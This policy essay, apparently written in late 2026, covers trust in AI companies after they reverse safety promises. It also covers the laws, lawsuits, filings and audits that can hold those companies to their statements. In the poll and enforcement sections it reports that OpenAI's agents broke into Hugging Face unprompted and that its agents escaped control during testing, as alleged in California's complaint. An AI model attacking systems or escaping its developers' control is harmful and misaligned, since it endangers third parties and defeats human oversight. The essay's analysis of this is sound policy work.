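Candour can also damage trust, though. Huppert and colleagues (2023) studied people who take nuanced moral positions, for example that lying is sometimes acceptable. A summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology concludes that hypocrisy has drawbacks but that admitting to moral nuance is "even worse". This is compatible with Jordan's finding, because the honest hypocrites in that research still condemned the act without exceptions. An AI company is therefore tempted to make an absolute promise. "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" sounds better than "we will pause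 unless a careless rival is close behind us", even if the second more accurately predicts what the company will do.

The best-known research on companies is *Corporate Hypocrisy* by Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009). In its three experiments, people read a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. They saw the company as more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct rather than after it. A contradicted statement could do the company more harm than good. A company could reduce the effect by warning people in advance that it might be criticized.

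Applied to AI, that finding has a slightly perverse implication. Anthropic published a detailed promise in 2023 and weakened it in 2026, so it should look more hypocritical than a rival that took the same risks but promised nothing, even though only Anthropic gave outsiders a standard to hold it to. The experiment on advance warnings suggests that a company could avoid this by saying, when it makes a promise, what might force it to reconsider.

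All these experiments measure how people react to a short text about someone they usually have no history with. A congressional aide who has dealt with a company for three years will have other evidence to judge it by.

### Do Americans trust AI companies?

Two large polls asked about AI in the last week of September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) asked about trust and safety standards, and *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives that poll's sample. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the other poll, by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

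| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, paraphrased | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
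| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8%, about right 25% |

Support for AI regulation seems to be growing. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans in its survey also wanted more. Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI.

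The percentages depend on the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In a recent Pew survey, 37% chose the middle answer, while 52% were "more concerned than excited" about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's question on trust had no middle answer, so some of its 74% may have been lukewarm rather than hostile. Still, more people were negative than positive in all five surveys.

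The Quinnipiac question didn't specify what people were trusting AI leaders to do. Someone could expect a chief executive to prevent a catastrophe and still not trust him with personal data. The Pew Research Center asked a more relevant question. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reported on December 4 that few Americans are confident that these leaders will act in the public's best interests, but the question covers the whole technology industry.

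These polls find distrust, but none of them links it to policy reversals. People have other reasons to be wary. Claims Journal mentions fears about jobs and electricity prices, and 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Many respondents have probably never heard of SB 1047 or compared OpenAI's testimony from 2023 and 2025.

A pollster could test the link between reversals and trust by adapting Robison's design. One group would read Altman's 2023 and 2025 statements on licensing, a second would read the same statements with OpenAI's explanation, and a third would read neither. All three groups would then say how much they trusted OpenAI. Any difference between them would show how the reversal affected trust, at least among people who had just been told about it.

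### Believing too much and believing too little

Officials who believe companies too readily may let them write their own rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that the AI industry would police itself. Executives agreed to outside safety assessments and tighter internal controls, but the measures were voluntary and took the place of new federal rules. In a Quinnipiac poll published the next day, 86% of Americans wanted companies to be *required* to meet independent standards. The difference may not matter much if the companies keep their word, but if they don't, the public may find out only after something has gone wrong.

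The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real warning as marketing. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview invited that suspicion because it both warned of the model's hacking ability and advertised the model. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Someone who had dismissed the whole announcement would have been wrong about exploiting flaws, the more dangerous ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents could attack a real company without anyone telling them to.

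In August, David Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to win favourable rules. Even if Sacks was right about the motive, the hacking ability was real. A company can issue a true warning for selfish reasons or attach a bad request to one.

A sceptical official can therefore act on a company's warning without fully believing it. Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, warns that its next model could help someone shut down a regional power grid and cause $2 billion in damage. The official thinks there is only a 10% chance that Tern is right. An outside test would cost $5 million and, if the danger is real, would have an even chance of catching it in time to prevent the damage. On average, the test would save 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $100 million, which is 20 times its cost. The same reasoning doesn't support the clause Tern wants against state safety laws, because that clause wouldn't help anyone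 find out whether the warning was true.

### Does punishing reversals reward stubbornness?

People who learn that they were wrong should change their minds, but a public that punishes every reversal discourages them from doing so. The German experiment suggests that this danger is real. On child vaccination, people were more likely to vote for a party that kept its position despite new scientific evidence than for one that changed its position because of it. During the debate over President Obama's health reforms, Van Houweling thought that Republicans who had already rejected the plan in public would, for the same reason, find it hard to compromise.

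This problem is especially acute for AI companies because AI changes so quickly. If critics had treated OpenAI's August 2026 request for a tougher SB 53 as just another flip-flop, they would have given the company a reason to keep quiet the next time one of its models revealed a gap in the law.

Critics can distinguish between changes of position by how well the company explains them. A company can state its old position, its new one, the evidence that persuaded it and when it had that evidence. Amodei did most of this in his June 2026 essay, and readers who disagree with his reasons can still check that Mythos came before the request. OpenAI has given no comparable account of its retreat from licensing.

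A company can easily invent a reason for a reversal afterwards, and Robison's results suggest that the public will often accept it. Dates can expose an invented reason. If a company says a test result changed its mind in May, but its lobbyists were already making the new request in March, the explanation is false or at least incomplete.

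## What makes a company's statements enforceable?

A company's statement is enforceable when a law lets somebody penalise the company for saying something false or for not doing what it said it would. American law now allows this for much of what AI companies say about their safety practices, products and finances, but not for what they ask of lawmakers.

| Statement | Who can act | Penalty | Main gap |
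|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Attorneys general of California and, as their laws take effect, New York and Illinois | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations outside California | The company can rewrite the framework |
| Claims about a product | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Court orders, and fines that vary by law | Vague claims are usually safe |
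| Filing to sell shares | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Investors' losses, fines | The law protects investors, not the public |
| Founding promise | State attorneys general and, within limits, donors | Court orders, damages | Few people can sue, and they can run out of time |
| White House Accord | Nobody directly | None | The promises are voluntary |

### Safety frameworks that bind their authors

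California's SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Suppose Tern, the invented AI company, promises in its framework to test every new model for six weeks. If Tern tests one for six days, California can fine it, even though Tern chose the six-week period and legislators did not.

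The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks, how the company manages them, or whether it follows its framework. A mistaken statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this exception among several concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another concession limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the law.

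New York's RAISE Act will also make large developers follow their published frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that lawmakers similarly cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois set the same reduced maximums, according to Latham & Watkins. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers. A $3 million fine is about 0.004% of what Anthropic raised from selling shares in November.

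The bigger weakness is that the company writes the promise and can rewrite it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to be good. Anthropic published the change and its justification on the day it dropped its promise to pause. Tern could cut its six weeks to one, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification three weeks later, though leaving the old text online in the meantime might count as misleading the public.

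The penalties may also tempt companies to promise less. The law requires a framework to cover ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but the group could not take the company to court itself. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Nolan (2026) wrote that the case might become the first test of the law.

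An attorney general also needs evidence, so SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may matter more than its fines. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the state and sue an employer that punishes them for it. An employee who sees a safety report leave out a bad test result no longer has to resign before speaking up.

### Specific claims and vague boasts

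The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Since 1983, it has treated a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the customer's choice. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Lawyers call a boast that is too vague to prove false "puffery", and the law mostly ignores it. An advertisement saying that Tern puts safety before speed is probably puffery, but one saying that Tern tests every new model for six weeks makes a factual claim, which could be checked against Tern's own records. Deception law therefore encourages companies, as SB 53 does, to say less and to say it vaguely.

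For a first offence, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop. Breaking the order can then cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies reportedly received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

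An FTC subpoena seeks evidence and does not mean the agency has found a violation. The agency also chooses whom to investigate, and the Trump administration had already fought Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models and over export controls. No public evidence shows that those disputes prompted the FTC's demands, and OpenAI received a subpoena too.

The states moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under its deceptive practices law and several other legal theories, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's own page on parental controls. Eight more attorneys general sued in October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). These cases mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, so we will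 learn little from them about OpenAI's statements on catastrophic risk.

California's suit of November 16 comes much closer to enforcing a company's statements. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under robust monitoring in secure environments, but removed safeguards from experimental models and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

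Under the older Unfair Competition Law, California has to show only that OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive people, not that anybody was hurt or that damage reached $1 billion. The law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counted each customer as a separate violation.

The case also shows how much an investigation depends on the company's cooperation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. By the state's account, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses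 the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. No court has tested any of these claims.

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups used the same law differently. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes warnings about AI from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, treats them as correct, and asks a court to restrain the companies. Private plaintiffs under this law must show they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main fear is a future catastrophe.

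The suit also gives executives a reason not to warn the public, because it uses such warnings as evidence against their own companies. SB 53 makes it harder to stay silent, because large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

### What a company tells its investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that describes its business and its main risks. Investors who buy the shares can sue over a materially false or misleading S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also take action, so a mistake in an S-1 can cost the company far more than one in a blog post.

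Anthropic's S-1 became public in October 2026. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one of them, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Listing a risk in a filing protects a company, because investors can't easily complain later about a danger they were told of. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted this warning included whatever its executives believed, particularly since Amodei had already said similar things in public. The filing therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic believes its public warnings.

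A company's statements to investors about its own plans are more revealing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also thought the filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic sounded more worried in Amodei's essays than in the filing, which investors could sue over.

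Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. This follows from the law, under which an accident that injured thousands of strangers belongs in an S-1 only because lawsuits, lost customers or new rules might then cost the shareholders money.

According to the advocacy groups' complaint, Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 warned that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. In 2024 Anthropic had argued that California should deter catastrophes by holding developers responsible afterwards. The threat of being held responsible deters a developer much less if the damage would far exceed what it and its insurers could pay.

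### Can anyone enforce a founding promise?

In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded and helped to fund. Musk said OpenAI had deceived him by taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit mission, but the jury found that he had waited too long to sue (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, or whether a court would have enforced them.

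Time limits on lawsuits work poorly for a promise to keep to an original purpose, because a company can move away from that purpose over ten years, and a donor who waits to be sure may lose the right to sue. Most other people who relied on the promise never had a right to sue.

State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can act on the public's behalf. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise its commercial arm after it accepted conditions, including that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. Part of OpenAI's founding promise became a commitment to officials who can take the company to court. After Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general to confirm that the arrangement was strong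 enough, but he was free to ignore the request.

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty, and they also have the most to gain when directors favor profit.

### Auditors whom the company chooses

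The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, relies on outside auditors instead of courts. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

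No law punishes a company that misses the deadline. But if a company falsely told its customers that it had an independent auditor, the FTC could treat that as deceptive because it is a specific factual claim. The agency has long enforced companies' privacy policies this way, even those that no law required.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. A late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days, and may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect its secrets.

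Those rules, like Anthropic's draft federal bill, still let a company choose a lenient auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Normally, factories chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

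A judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its developer is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so findings about pollution auditors may not fully apply to AI auditors. But the difficulty of checking gives AI auditors more room to be lenient. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but since 2002 a separate board has inspected the firms that audit listed American companies, and AI auditing has no such board.

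Even an honest auditor can only apply the standard it is given. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that Illinois's audits will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. NetChoice (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill, objected that frontier AI has no recognised auditing standards or certified auditors, so companies could be fined for missing a requirement they had no way to meet. This is a fair reason for delay, and Illinois did put the audits off until 2028, but it is also a reason for the state to help write the standards, since otherwise the companies and the firms they hire will write them.

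The companies have already influenced the rules. Illinois lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and what the audit must contain after Anthropic and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5. The NYU Stern Center found that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations strongly influenced by industry.

### Why the law leaves requests alone

All these laws concern facts about a company's conduct, products or finances. A prosecutor may be able to charge Tern with making a false statement if it tells a Senate committee that it tested a model for six weeks and it didn't. But Tern breaks no law by telling the committee that it supports licences while its lobbyists ask the chairman to drop them.

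The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and courts interpret that right broadly. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, railways had run a publicity campaign for stricter laws on their competitors, the lorry firms, and had made their material look as though it came from independent groups. The Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, even though it was deceptive.

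Factual claims get less protection, even during a political argument. In 2002, California's highest court let an activist sue Nike over statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, although Nike had made them to answer its critics. By that reasoning, someone could challenge OpenAI's assurances about its testing environment in court, but not its change of position on licensing.

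There are good reasons for this gap. If a law required companies' private requests to match their public views, an official would have to decide whether they did. Anthropic and its critics argued about that for weeks over one draft and could not agree. The official could also punish a company for compromising or changing its mind, and a government that disliked the company would be tempted to use that power.

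### Should companies have to publish their drafts?

Disclosure would be a milder remedy, because companies could ask for anything as long as the public could see it. Federal lobbying reports already list the bills a company worked on, whom it contacted and how much it spent, but not whether it supported or opposed each bill.

The simplest proposal is to require lobbyists to report whether a client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill, as Colorado already does. This would fill many of the blanks in a table of companies' positions and make it harder for companies to hide behind a trade association. It would not have exposed the problem with Anthropic's draft, because Anthropic could truthfully have reported that it "supports federal AI safety legislation".

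Transparency International and other campaigners call a fuller version a legislative footprint, a public record of who influenced a bill and how. Members of the European Parliament who draft its reports already have to list the organisations that gave them input. For AI bills, the record could include any text a company supplied, so readers could compare it clause by clause with the company's published proposals.

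The main objection is that publicity would make advice less candid. Congressional staff often need technical help, and Amodei gives this as the reason for Anthropic's draft. If every rough draft became public, a company might send only text that its lawyers had made harmless, or explain its wishes by phone. A small company might decide not to help at all. Candour is also useful when a company admits that its earlier proposal would not work.

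Companies might also fight such a rule in court. PPC Land reported that xAI has challenged a California law that makes AI developers describe their training data, arguing that it compels speech and destroys trade secrets. The Supreme Court upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law in 1954, but that law dealt mainly with who was paying for lobbying, not with the documents lobbyists handed over.

Delaying publication would answer much of the objection. If Congress published a company's draft only when a committee voted on the bill, staff could still ask for rough text, the company could still withdraw a bad idea, and the public would see the draft before the bill became law. Phone calls would remain private, but a preemption clause is hard to dictate by phone, and its exact wording determines what states can still do.

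A member of Congress who receives a draft from a company can usually publish it, or tell the company beforehand that the office publishes whatever text it is given. Members can start doing this without Congress passing anything.
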